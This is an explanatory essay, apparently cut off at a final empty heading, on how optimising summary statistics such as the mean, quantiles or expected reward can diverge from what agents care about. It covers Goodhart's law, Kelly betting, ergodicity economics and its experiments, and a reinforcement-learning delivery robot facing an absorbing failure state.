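# Optimising summary statistics as proxies for the outcomes agents care about

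## What it means to optimise a summary statistic

A summary statistic is one number computed from a distribution of possible outcomes, such as its mean, median or 5th percentile. Agents that choose under uncertainty, whether people, firms or computer programs, usually compare options by such a number rather than by their full distributions. An investor looks for the highest expected return, a forecaster tries to get the best accuracy score, and engineers train an AI system to collect as much reward as it can. The number serves as a proxy, a quantity the agent optimises in place of what it cares about, and the option that scores best may not lead to the best outcomes.

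### Four statistics and four different winners

Suppose a person can draw one ticket from one of four boxes, each holding 100 tickets. Every ticket in box A pays £30. In box B, 96 tickets pay £50 and the other four cost the holder £200 each. In box C, 60 tickets pay £70 and the other 40 pay nothing. In box D, ten tickets pay £1,000 and the other 90 cost the holder £10 each.

Write $Y$ for the payoff. The mean, or expected value, weights each payoff by its probability:

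$$E[Y] = \sum_i p_i\, y_i$$

For box D this gives 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 10 = £91. The median and the 5th percentile are both quantiles. The quantile at level $\alpha$ is the smallest payoff $y$ for which at least a share $\alpha$ of the tickets pay $y$ or less:

$$q_\alpha = \min\{\,y : P(Y \le y) \ge \alpha\,\}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 gives the median, and setting it to 0.05 gives the 5th percentile. Banks usually flip the sign, so that a loss becomes a positive number, and call the result value at risk: $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = -q_\alpha$.

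Expected shortfall is the average loss within the worst share $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(E[Y\,\mathbf{1}_{\{Y\le q_\alpha\}}] + q_\alpha\,\big(\alpha - P(Y\le q_\alpha)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the condition beside it holds and zero otherwise, so the first term collects every payoff at or below the quantile. The second term removes the surplus when those payoffs make up more than the share $\alpha$. Box B needs this correction because averaging every payoff at or below the 5th percentile would include the whole box and give a gain of £40. Its worst five tickets are the four that cost £200 and one that pays £50, an average loss of £150. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain why the simpler average fails in such cases, and Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that "conditional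 value at risk" is another name for the corrected quantity.

| Box | Mean (£) | Median (£) | 5th percentile (£) | Expected shortfall at 5% (£ lost; lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | **−30** |
| B | 40 | 50 | **50** | 150 |
| C | 42 | **70** | 0 | 0 |
| D | **91** | −10 | −10 | 10 |

Each column has a different winner, although the boxes are the same. Box B shows how much a statistic can leave out. If its four bad tickets each cost £20,000 instead of £200, the 5th percentile would still be £50, while the mean would fall to −£752 and the expected shortfall would rise to £15,990. An agent that chooses by the 5th percentile has no reason to care what happens in the worst 4% of cases.

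Value at risk can also make diversification look dangerous, which is the defect that troubles Acerbi and Tasche most. One draw from box B has a 5th percentile of £50. Two independent draws have a combined 5th percentile of −£150, because the chance that at least one goes badly is 7.8%, which is above 5%. The expected shortfall of the two draws together is £158, well below the £300 total of their separate expected shortfalls. For any distribution, the combined expected shortfall never exceeds the sum of the separate ones.

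### Expected value and expected utility

Economists and philosophers do give the mean a special standing, but it is the mean of utility. Expected value averages an outcome in its own units, such as pounds. Expected utility first converts each outcome into a number on a scale built to represent the agent's preferences over gambles, and then averages those numbers:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\, u(y_i)$$

Daniel Bernoulli gave the classic reason for the conversion in 1738. A lottery ticket offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, so its expected value is 10,000 ducats. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket, but a pauper may not. Bernoulli's explanation was that each extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. If utility is the logarithm of final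 wealth, a buyer who starts with 100,000 ducats and pays 9,000 for the ticket is as well off as if he held about 100,500 for certain, while a buyer who starts with 10,000 is as well off as if he held about 4,600.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions under which an agent's choices fit this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists four. Put plainly:

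- the agent can compare any two gambles (completeness);
- its preferences do not run in circles (transitivity);
- if one gamble is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one (continuity);
- mixing the same extra gamble into two options, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers (independence).

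Any agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it were maximising the mean of some utility scale. The scale is fixed except for its zero point and unit, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The proof constructs a utility scale by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $p$ at which the agent would be indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. Every lottery then reduces to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the probability of the best outcome equals the lottery's mean utility. An agent that wants the best outcome to be as likely as possible will therefore choose the lottery with the highest mean utility.

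So the mean suits utility because von Neumann and Morgenstern designed the scale that way. Money, exam points and lives saved have their own units, and the theorem does not in general justify averaging them. Suppose the person at the boxes needs £60 tonight for the last train home and cares about nothing else. Utility is 1 for any payoff of at least £60 and 0 for anything less, so expected utility is the chance of getting home. That chance is 60% with box C, 10% with box D and zero with the other two, even though box D has more than twice the expected money of box C.

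A scale can also rank every outcome correctly and still give misleading averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose that walking dry with free hands scores 10, walking dry with an umbrella scores 5 and getting wet scores 0. Taking the umbrella then has the higher mean, 5 against 4. If the same three outcomes score 8, 4 and 2, leaving it at home has the higher mean, 4.4 against 4, even though both scales rank the outcomes identically.

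Whether the mean is right even for utility remains disputed, and much of the dispute concerns independence. Most people prefer a 10% chance of 5 million dollars to an 11% chance of 1 million. Most also prefer 1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953 that no utility scale fits both preferences. The first requires

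$$0.10\,u(5\text{m}) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(1\text{m})$$

and the second requires the opposite inequality. Some defenders of expected utility reply that the outcomes need a fuller description, since ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million also brings regret.

Others give up independence. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory multiplies each step up in utility by a function $r(p)$, where $p$ is the chance of doing at least that well. If $r(p) = p^2$ and every pound counts equally, box D falls in value from £91 to about 10p, and box B comes first at £30.40, just ahead of box A. Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse an even bet of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110, at every level of wealth, must also refuse an even bet of losing 1,000 dollars or gaining any sum. This gives the view some support, because it shows that ordinary caution about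 small bets is hard to explain by the declining value of money alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main objection to dropping independence is that agents who do so may make plans they later refuse to carry out. Neither side treats the mean of money or points as a general guide to choice.

Another, older defence of averaging appeals to the long run, because over many repeated bets the total approaches the mean times the number of bets. This holds when gains add up, but when they compound, a single agent experiences a growth rate, which can be negative even when the mean gain is positive.

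### Dropping information and measuring the wrong thing

Choosing by a single number can fail because the number measures the outcome poorly, or because it summarises accurate measurements in a way that leaves out something important. Hospital waiting times illustrate the second failure. Suppose the managers of an emergency department want patients to wait as little as possible, so they minimise the mean wait. On one day, nine patients wait ten minutes and one waits fifteen hours, for a mean of 99 minutes. On another day, all ten wait two hours, for a mean of 120 minutes. The first day has the better mean. Waiting time is the right outcome here, and the staff have recorded it accurately, but the mean doesn't show that one patient waited fifteen hours. In other settings, the missing information may be the effect of compounding, an irreversible failure, or a rare and very large event.

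Now suppose the clock starts only when a clerk registers the patient. Managers can cut the recorded wait by registering people later, while the queue outside grows. Switching from the mean to the median or the 95th percentile does not help, because every statistic of the recorded wait has the same flaw. The trouble lies in the quantity itself. Let $V$ be the true value, what the agent cares about, let $U$ be the score it optimises, and let $X$ be the error, the difference between them:

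$$U = V + X$$

The equation always holds because $X$ is defined as $U - V$. When somebody pushes $U$ upwards, the effect on $V$ depends on how large $X$ can become, how often it takes extreme values, and whether it rises as $V$ falls. In the hospital example, if shorter recorded waits count as a higher score, registering patients late raises $X$ without increasing $V$.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better statistic can restore information that the old one dropped, but it cannot correct bad measurements, and better measurements do not stop an average from hiding a disastrous outcome. A firm that maximises its average customer rating may face both problems, because the average can hide a few badly treated customers and the ratings may partly reflect how insistently staff ask for five stars.

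### Heavy tails and absorbing states

The damage a statistic can conceal depends a good deal on how outcomes are distributed. A distribution is heavy-tailed when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Book sales are heavy-tailed. Most titles sell few copies, and a single bestseller can outsell everything else on a shelf combined. Adult heights are not heavy-tailed, and one more person in a room barely changes the average height. Between $y = 10$ and $y = 20$, the probability of exceeding $y$ falls by a factor of about 22,000 if it is $e^{-y}$, but only by a factor of four if it is $y^{-2}$.

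An absorbing state is one that an agent or system cannot leave after entering it. A houseplant that gets the right amount of water on average over the year, but none in July, is dead by August, and later watering will not revive it. The yearly average does not show this. Bankruptcy can also be an absorbing state for a firm, and extinction is one for a species.

### Goodhart's law

Optimising a score that differs from the outcome tends to make the mismatch worse. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

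At least four mechanisms can produce this result. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines them formally. It builds on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which uses examples about height and basketball.

- Regressional: selecting for a high $U$ also selects for a high $X$, since either one raises the score. Height does help in basketball, but a randomly chosen seven-footer will probably play less well than his height suggests.
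- Extremal: very high scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship between $U$ and $V$ no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the agent acts on something that merely correlates with its goal, and the action does not carry through to the goal. Someone who takes up basketball in order to grow taller makes this mistake.
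- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, exploit the fact that somebody is selecting on $U$. Aspiring professionals can lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the mechanisms often occur together and that Goodhart's original claim was narrower than their categories. The mechanisms differ in severity. Regressional error is present whenever $U$ is an imperfect measure of $V$, but where it is the only problem, the option with the highest score is usually still the best bet, though the agent will expect too much of it. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If so, a proxy's good performance under light optimisation is only weak evidence that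 it will perform well under heavy optimisation.

Whether extra optimisation pressure is wasted or harmful depends on the error $X$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the score is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful, and they prove that the tail of $X$ determines which case applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the link between $X$ and the true value $V$ also matters. In one of its worked cases, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the true value is small, so maximising the score minimises the true value.

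## Compounding gains: when the average grows and almost every path shrinks

Savings, populations and epidemics grow or shrink by a percentage of their current size, so successive changes multiply together. The mean of such a quantity can rise without limit while almost every path falls towards zero. An agent who cares only about wealth can therefore end up poor by maximising mean wealth.

### A coin toss that multiplies wealth

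Suppose a woman starts with £100 and stakes all of it on a fair coin, round after round. Heads raises her wealth by 50% and tails cuts it by 40%. The average factor per round is

$$\frac{1.5 + 0.6}{2} = 1.05$$

so her mean wealth grows by 5% a round. After two rounds she has £225, £90, £90 or £36, each with the same probability. The mean is £110.25, yet she has lost money in three cases out of four, because a win and a loss together leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had.

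After $T$ rounds with $H$ heads, her wealth is $W_T = W_0 \times 1.5^{H} \times 0.6^{\,T-H}$. Over a long run the share of heads approaches one half, and the growth of a single path settles to its time-average growth rate:

$$g = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} = \tfrac12 \ln 1.5 + \tfrac12 \ln 0.6 \approx -0.053$$

That is a loss of about 5.1% a round. After 100 rounds the mean is about 131 times the starting wealth, or a little over £13,000, while the median is about 0.005 times, or 52p. She needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, which has a roughly 14% chance of happening. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, explain the gap by considering many players. At any moment most have lost money, but a small minority have become so rich that their fortunes dominate the average.

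A quantity is ergodic when its average over time on one path equals its average over many parallel paths. The change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic here, but the percentage change is not, since it averages +5% across players and compounds to −5% along a path.

The mean becomes a better guide when an agent can share in many paths at once. If the woman divides her wealth equally among three independent coins and evens out the amounts after every round, her long-run growth rises from −5.1% to about +1.6% a round. As she adds more coins, it approaches 5%.

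### The stake that grows fastest

She could also stake less. If she bets a fraction $f$ of her wealth on each toss and keeps the rest in her pocket, heads multiplies her wealth by $1 + 0.5f$ and tails by $1 - 0.4f$. Her long-run growth rate is then

$$g(f) = \tfrac12\ln(1+0.5f) + \tfrac12\ln(1-0.4f)$$

It peaks where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{0.5}{1+0.5f} = \frac{0.4}{1-0.4f} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f^* = 0.25$$

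If she bets a quarter of her wealth each round, a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so it grows by about 0.6% a round.

| Share of wealth staked | Mean after 100 rounds (multiple of start) | Median after 100 rounds | Chance of finishing ahead | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.86 | 1.59 | 82% | +0.47% |
| 25% | 3.46 | 1.86 | 69% | +0.62% |
| 50% | 11.8 | 1.00 | 46% | 0 |
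| 100% | 131 | 0.005 | 14% | −5.1% |

At a stake of half of one's wealth, a win and a loss cancel exactly, so the typical path stops growing. With any larger stake, the typical path loses money in the long run, even though the coin is favourable and a larger stake always raises the expected value.

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the rule behind this calculation in 1956, and it now bears his name. He imagined a gambler who receives tips about race results over a noisy private wire. Kelly proved that, at fair odds, the maximum growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. The gambler reaches this rate by maximising the expected logarithm of his capital at every bet. Kelly used the logarithm because the logarithms of successive growth factors add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them, not because he supposed that gamblers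 value money logarithmically. His rule never puts everything on a double-or-nothing bet, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman proved two stronger results for favourable games. With probability one, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to that of a bettor using any essentially different strategy grows without limit. Kelly's rule also minimises the expected time to reach a wealth target as that target becomes very large.

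Both theorems concern the long run, but *Optimal Betting* (2025) describes Kelly's strategy as "rather aggressive", with large fluctuations in wealth along the way. A bettor who stakes 25% on this coin has a 14% chance of losing more than half her money over 100 rounds. Misjudging the odds can also lead her to bet too little, which slows growth, or too much, which can reverse it. If heads comes up with probability $p$, the growth-maximising stake is $4.5p - 2$. Somebody who believes that this fair coin lands heads 56% of the time will stake 52% of her wealth and slowly lose it. Many gamblers therefore stake half of what Kelly's formula recommends, or less.

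### The claim of ergodicity economics

Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, has used examples like this coin to criticise economics more broadly. In *Evaluating Gambles Using Dynamics* (2016), he and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued that a theory of choice should begin with how wealth changes over time. An expected value averages over every way a series of gambles could turn out, but a person lives through only one of them. Peters and his collaborators call this research programme ergodicity economics.

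They first establish how gains combine, then look for a function of wealth, called the ergodicity transformation, whose changes have the same average over time as across parallel paths. When gains add, the function is wealth itself, and the agent should maximise expected value. When gains multiply, it is the logarithm of wealth, and the agent should follow the Kelly criterion. On this account, a person who refuses a gamble with a positive expected value may do so because it would shrink her wealth over time, not because she has a special taste for caution.

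Peters and Hulme, in *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*, go further and argue that expected utility fails by its own standard. Suppose an agent's utility is her wealth in pounds. If she stakes everything on the coin toss each round, her expected utility rises by 5% a round while her actual utility falls towards zero. They argue that a curved utility function does not help in general, because more wealth still means more utility, so an agent who fails to maximise wealth in the long run also fails to maximise utility.

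They illustrate this with an investor who decides how much of a risky asset to hold and can borrow without interest. The asset has drift $\mu$, its average rate of return, and volatility $\sigma$, the size of its random swings. Leverage $l$ is the ratio of her holding to her wealth, and her long-run growth rate is $l\mu - l^2\sigma^2/2$. Suppose she has power utility,

$$u(W) = \frac{W^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

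where $\eta$ measures risk aversion. It is zero for someone who cares only about the expected amount of money, and as it approaches 1 the agent's choices become those of someone with logarithmic utility. The two theories then recommend different leverage:

$$l_{\text{growth}} = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad l_{\text{utility}} = \frac{\mu}{\eta\,\sigma^2}$$

With a drift of 5% and a volatility of 20%, the growth-maximising leverage is 1.25. An investor with $\eta = 0.25$ would choose a leverage of 5, and her wealth would shrink at a continuous rate of 25% a year.

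The range of leverage that avoids such losses runs from zero to $2\mu/\sigma^2$. Peters and Hulme call this range small, but it includes the leverage chosen by every investor whose $\eta$ is above one half. An investor with $\eta = 2$ holds half the Kelly amount of the asset, and her wealth still grows at about 2.3% a year, against 3.1% for Kelly. The argument exposes a real problem for agents with little risk aversion. For more cautious agents, it shows only that they accept slower growth in return for a smoother path, which is what they say they want.

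### Samuelson's objection and later critics

The economist Paul Samuelson attacked the growth-rate criterion in papers published in 1971 and 1979. Harry Markowitz, who founded modern portfolio theory, supported it and had argued for Kelly's strategy in a 1959 book, as *The numeraire property and long-term growth optimality for drawdown-constrained investments* (2012) recounts.

Samuelson accepted that the Kelly investor almost certainly ends up richer than a rival in the long run, but he denied that this makes her strategy better for everyone, because the rare cases in which she ends up poorer may matter more. After 100 tosses of the coin, the Kelly bettor, who stakes a quarter of her wealth each time, is richer than a bettor who stakes everything in about 96% of cases. Her mean final wealth is 3.5 times what she started with, while the other bettor's is 131 times, because the remaining 4%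 of cases include enormous fortunes. If every pound counts equally, those fortunes make staking everything the better choice. With $\eta = 2$, the bad outcomes count for more and the best stake is about 12.5% of wealth.

A longer horizon does not remove this disagreement. With independent rounds and power utility, the expectation splits into identical factors,

$$E\big[W_T^{\,1-\eta}\big] = W_0^{\,1-\eta}\,\Big(E\big[R^{\,1-\eta}\big]\Big)^{T}$$

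where $R$ is the growth factor in one round. The stake that is best for one round is therefore best for a million. Breiman's theorem also holds, so the Kelly bettor will almost surely overtake this agent, and the agent will still have no reason to copy her.

Defenders of growth can reply that utility functions are hard to use in practice. *The numeraire property and long-term growth optimality for drawdown-constrained investments* argues that different ways of asking people about their utility functions systematically give different answers, and that for many utility functions the best investment depends on a horizon that a long-run investor can only choose arbitrarily. As a compromise, the paper keeps growth as the aim but lets investors express caution by limiting the drawdown, the fall in wealth from its previous peak.

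Ergodicity economics revived the dispute. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) objected that expected utility is a static theory and makes no assumption about averages over time. They also gave a case in which long-run growth is a poor guide to a single decision. One option brings a large loss for certain, and the other brings an almost certain gain with a negligible chance of an even larger loss. Maximising the growth rate can mean choosing the certain loss. If the larger loss would wipe out the agent's wealth, for instance, the expected logarithm of her wealth is minus infinity however small the chance of that loss, so an agent who maximises it would rather lose 99% of her wealth for certain.

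Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation "with a new metaphysical justification". In their view, any general theory of choice under uncertainty must include psychology, which ergodicity economics tries to leave out. Hulme and colleagues argued in the same journal that year that the criticism rests on a theoretical misunderstanding and that uncertainty remains large in the settings where their model applies. They also pointed to laboratory experiments in which their theory and expected utility predict different behaviour.

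Both sides accept the arithmetic of the coin but disagree over whether near-certainty of ending up ahead is enough to settle a choice. Peters and Hulme rely on a guarantee that holds only in the limit, and they acknowledge that the expected-utility maximiser may come out ahead over any finite period. Samuelson's side requires agents to give weight to outcomes that none of them is likely to see, and this requirement becomes extreme over long horizons.

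### Which paths decide expected utility

In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) work out exactly which outcomes an expected-utility maximiser must attend to. At the start, their agent chooses a policy, such as staking a fixed share of wealth, and keeps to it for $T$ rounds.

Final wealth depends on how many heads come up and not on their order. If $q$ is the share of heads, a bettor who stakes everything ends with $W_T = e^{r(q)T}$ times her starting wealth, where

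$$r(q) = q\ln 1.5 + (1-q)\ln 0.6$$

As the number of rounds grows, any share of heads other than one half becomes exponentially rare. Its probability is roughly $e^{-I(q)T}$. For independent tosses, $I(q)$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$I(q) = q\ln\frac{q}{0.5} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.5}$$

It is zero at one half and rises on either side.

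Now combine the probability with the payoff. Under power utility, the size of the contribution that paths with share $q$ make to expected utility is roughly proportional to

$$e^{[(1-\eta)\,r(q)\;-\;I(q)]\,T}$$

When $T$ is large, a sum of exponentials consists almost entirely of the term with the largest exponent (the Laplace principle). One share of heads therefore supplies nearly all of the expected utility, and it is generally not one half. For an agent with $\eta$ below 1, that share is better than typical because utility has no upper limit. If $\eta$ is above 1, as economists usually assume, utility falls without limit as wealth nears zero, so the share is worse than typical.

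Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the expected value of the coin toss. The exponent is then largest at

$$q^* = \frac{0.5 \times 1.5}{0.5\times 1.5 + 0.5\times 0.6} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 71\%$$

On a path with 71% heads, wealth grows by about 15.4% a round, while the probability of such a path falls by about 9% a round. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.05, the factor by which the mean grows each round. Over 100 rounds, only about one path in 62,000 has 71 or more heads, but those paths account for 59% of the mean. For a bettor with $\eta = 2$ who stakes everything, paths with 29% heads contribute most to expected utility, and the gamble is as bad for her as a certain loss of 14% a round.

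Logarithmic utility is the exception. On a path with an atypical share of heads, the logarithm of wealth grows only in proportion to $T$, while the probability of such a path shrinks exponentially. Rare paths therefore contribute little to expected utility when $T$ is large, so the typical share of heads determines the best bet, and the agent bets the Kelly fraction.

Eden and colleagues show that every other power-utility investor chooses the portfolio that Kelly would recommend for a distorted set of frequencies. The bettor with $\eta = 2$ who stakes 12.5% on the fair coin, for example, behaves like a Kelly bettor who expects 47% heads. Over a long enough horizon, an investor with power utility would also refuse to give up even a tiny fixed fraction of her wealth each period for a perfect forecast of how often good and bad periods will occur. Nearly all of her expected utility depends on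 one frequency, and she has already chosen the best policy for it.

An agent who hopes for great wealth and dreads ruin has to track two frequencies. Eden and colleagues illustrate this with a stock and cash. Each period, the stock gains 10% with probability 95% and loses 80% otherwise, while cash loses 3% of its real value. The investor's utility is $u(W) = W - 1/W$, which is almost linear when she is rich and falls without limit as her wealth approaches zero.

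An investor who cared only about expected wealth would put everything into the stock, for a certainty-equivalent growth rate of about 5.4% a period. The typical path would grow by about 1% a period, so over a long horizon the all-stock investor would almost never end in ruin. The investor with two-sided utility still holds only about 87% in stock, because above that level the vanishingly rare paths to near-ruin outweigh the rare paths to great wealth. Her certainty-equivalent growth rate falls to about 4.3%. A Kelly investor would hold about 82%.

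An economist watching this investor would probably see only years in which her wealth grew. He would conclude that she was indifferent to risk and find her caution puzzling, because the outcomes that explain it almost never happen. She can recover the missing growth by splitting her money between two funds at the start and never transferring any between them. One fund holds only stock, and the other about half stock and half cash. Each suits one of the two frequencies that matter to her, and together they match the growth rate she could reach with a perfect forecast.

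This work supports Samuelson on what expected utility requires, since logarithmic utility is a special case. It also makes Peters's complaint more precise, because the choice depends on scenarios that hardly any agent will experience. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether agents ought to behave this way, and they acknowledge that applying expected utility to very long horizons may stretch it "beyond plausibility".

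The probability of 71% heads is easy to calculate for a fair coin, but in practice an investor has to estimate the corresponding probability for a market from a model, because she cannot observe such events directly. The estimate depends on details that don't affect the typical path. For example, if good years tend to follow good years and bad years tend to follow bad ones, unusual proportions of good years become more likely, even when the long-run proportion stays the same.

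### Whether people adapt to multiplicative gambles

Researchers have tested learning algorithms on the same coin toss, but most of the evidence about human choice comes from laboratory gambles. Ergodicity economics predicts that a person's measured risk aversion, $\eta$, will be 0 when gains add up and 1 when they multiply. Under the rival model in these experiments, each person's $\eta$ is the same in both settings.

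In an early test, Haghani and Dewey gave 61 people 25 dollars each and half an hour to bet on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time, with winnings capped at 250 dollars. Kelly's rule recommends staking 20% of wealth on each toss. *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average stake was about 15%, but behaviour varied widely. About 28% of the players lost everything, and 18 of them at some point bet all their money on one toss. Because all the bets were multiplicative, the experiment could not show whether people adjust to the way gains combine.

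Meder and colleagues varied how gains combined. Eighteen participants at a laboratory in Denmark began each of two days with 1,000 kroner, about 155 dollars. They first learned, by watching, how each of several abstract images changed their wealth. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other it multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, from roughly a half to roughly two. Participants then made 312 choices a day between two gambles, each with an even chance of producing either of two images. The experimenters did not tell them how gains combined and hid the outcomes until the end of the day, when a computer picked ten of the chosen gambles and applied them to real money.

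Estimated risk aversion was higher on the multiplicative day than on the additive day for all 18 participants, by an average of 1.00 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.17). The most likely values were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day, both close to the predictions. The raw choices supported the theory less consistently. In 25 of the 312 choices, an agent with linear utility and one with logarithmic utility would pick different gambles. On these choices, participants picked the logarithmic agent's gamble 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that they would favour the linear agent's gamble on the additive day, but they split almost evenly.

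Critics raised several other explanations. Doctor, Wakker and Wang argued that the two days differed in how ambiguous the outcomes were and in how hard the probabilities were to calculate. The learning phase also kept wealth between zero and 5,000 kroner, which discarded different kinds of path on each day. In addition, the experimenters tested a version of expected utility that treats each gamble separately, but Goldstein has argued that a version in which people look ahead over several periods predicts a similar change in risk aversion.

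*The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) used stated-choice questions, with and without a time limit. According to Skjold and colleagues' summary, people became more cautious with multiplicative gambles only when they had to decide quickly.

Skjold and colleagues designed their experiment to answer several of the criticisms, and registered the design and analysis before collecting data. They recruited 68 people in Copenhagen and excluded ten, eight of them for failing to learn the images well enough. The remaining 58 could always see their wealth on the screen, and it changed after each of the 160 choices in a session. Their pay depended on how much they had at the end. The researchers also removed the limits on wealth during learning but kept some controls in the decision phase.

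Every participant was again more risk averse with multiplicative gambles than with additive ones. The group estimate of risk aversion was 0.10 for additive gambles (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 for multiplicative gambles (0.66 to 1.46). People who were more cautious than average in one session tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44), but changing the gambles had a much larger effect than these personal differences.

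The new experiment makes it hard to argue that each person has one fixed $\eta$ across gambles, at least in this kind of game. It does not test the forward-looking version of expected utility that Goldstein defends. It is also not an independent replication, since Hulme worked on both Danish experiments and Peters co-authored the later one. Participants could win money but not lose any of their own, and both teams excluded people with training in finance or mathematics. Meder and colleagues limit their conclusion to in-game wealth and note that decisions about real wealth may involve more complicated dynamics and longer horizons.

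## Failure states an agent cannot leave

In the multiplicative coin toss, the player always has something left to stake, so a long enough run of heads would restore her fortune. A bankrupt firm or a destroyed machine cannot recover this way. When an agent can enter an absorbing state, meaning one it cannot leave, its results depend on how much it collects before it gets there. An average over a single round does not capture this.

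### A robot with two routes

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The average reward per trip is 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points on the direct route and 80 on the safe one.

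The per-trip average favours the direct route however many trips lie ahead, because it describes only a robot that is still working. The expected total does not have this flaw. To complete its $k$-th delivery on the direct route, the robot must survive $k$ trips, so its expected total after $n$ trips is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 90 \times 0.99^{k} = 8{,}910\,(1-0.99^{n})$$

The safe route yields $80n$ points over $n$ trips. The direct route is ahead until trip 23, when the safe route overtakes it by 1,840 points to 1,839. After 100 trips, only 37% of robots on the direct route would still be working. The expected total on that route can never exceed 8,910 points, while the total on the safe route grows without limit.

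The owner's mistake would therefore be to maximise the expected value of one trip when the robot has many to make. Baumann and colleagues use the robot to introduce a broader criticism of expected reward. Under their strict definition, the direct route is not ergodic, because the average reward across many robots on the first trip is 89.1, but any single robot's average over unlimited time is zero. Baumann and colleagues also give a weaker definition, which compares the two averages only in the distant future. The direct route meets this definition because the average across many robots also falls to zero as they are destroyed.

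Counting by trips assumes that a faster robot gets no extra work. If the robot can start a new delivery as soon as it finishes the last, it can make two trips on the direct route in the time the safe route takes for one. The safe route's expected total then overtakes the direct route's only after about 1,900 time steps, when both are near 7,600 points and about 85% of the robots on the direct route are out of action. An owner who plans to retire the robot after 1,000 steps would get a higher expected total from the direct route.

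Discounting also changes the answer. Engineers who train such agents usually multiply each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below one, for every round of delay. If $\gamma$ applies to each trip and the robot can make any number of trips, the two routes are worth

$$V_{\text{direct}} = \frac{89.1}{1-0.99\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{safe}} = \frac{80}{1-\gamma}$$

The safe route is worth more only if $\gamma$ is above 9.1/9.9, or about 0.92. A factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance on every trip that the deliveries will end for an unrelated reason, so an extra 1% chance matters little. If the discount applies to each time step and the faster robot gets more work, the route through the crowd is worth more even with a factor of 0.999 per step. Baumann and colleagues leave the connection between discounting and ergodicity in such problems as an open question.

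| What the owner maximises | Direct route (points) | Safe route (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward on one trip | **89** | 80 |
| Expected total over 100 trips | 5,649 | **8,000** |
| Expected total over 1,000 time steps | **5,649** | 4,000 |
| Discounted total, factor 0.9 a trip | **817** | 800 |
| Discounted total, factor 0.99 a trip | 4,477 | **8,000** |

The owner could also keep the per-trip average and subtract the cost of losing the robot. The two routes are then equal if that cost is 910 points, because 89.1 − 0.01 × 910 = 80. The company can replace a destroyed robot and continue making trips, so destruction is an absorbing state only for the robot. If a new robot costs less than 910 points, the company should use the direct route indefinitely.

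### Double or nothing

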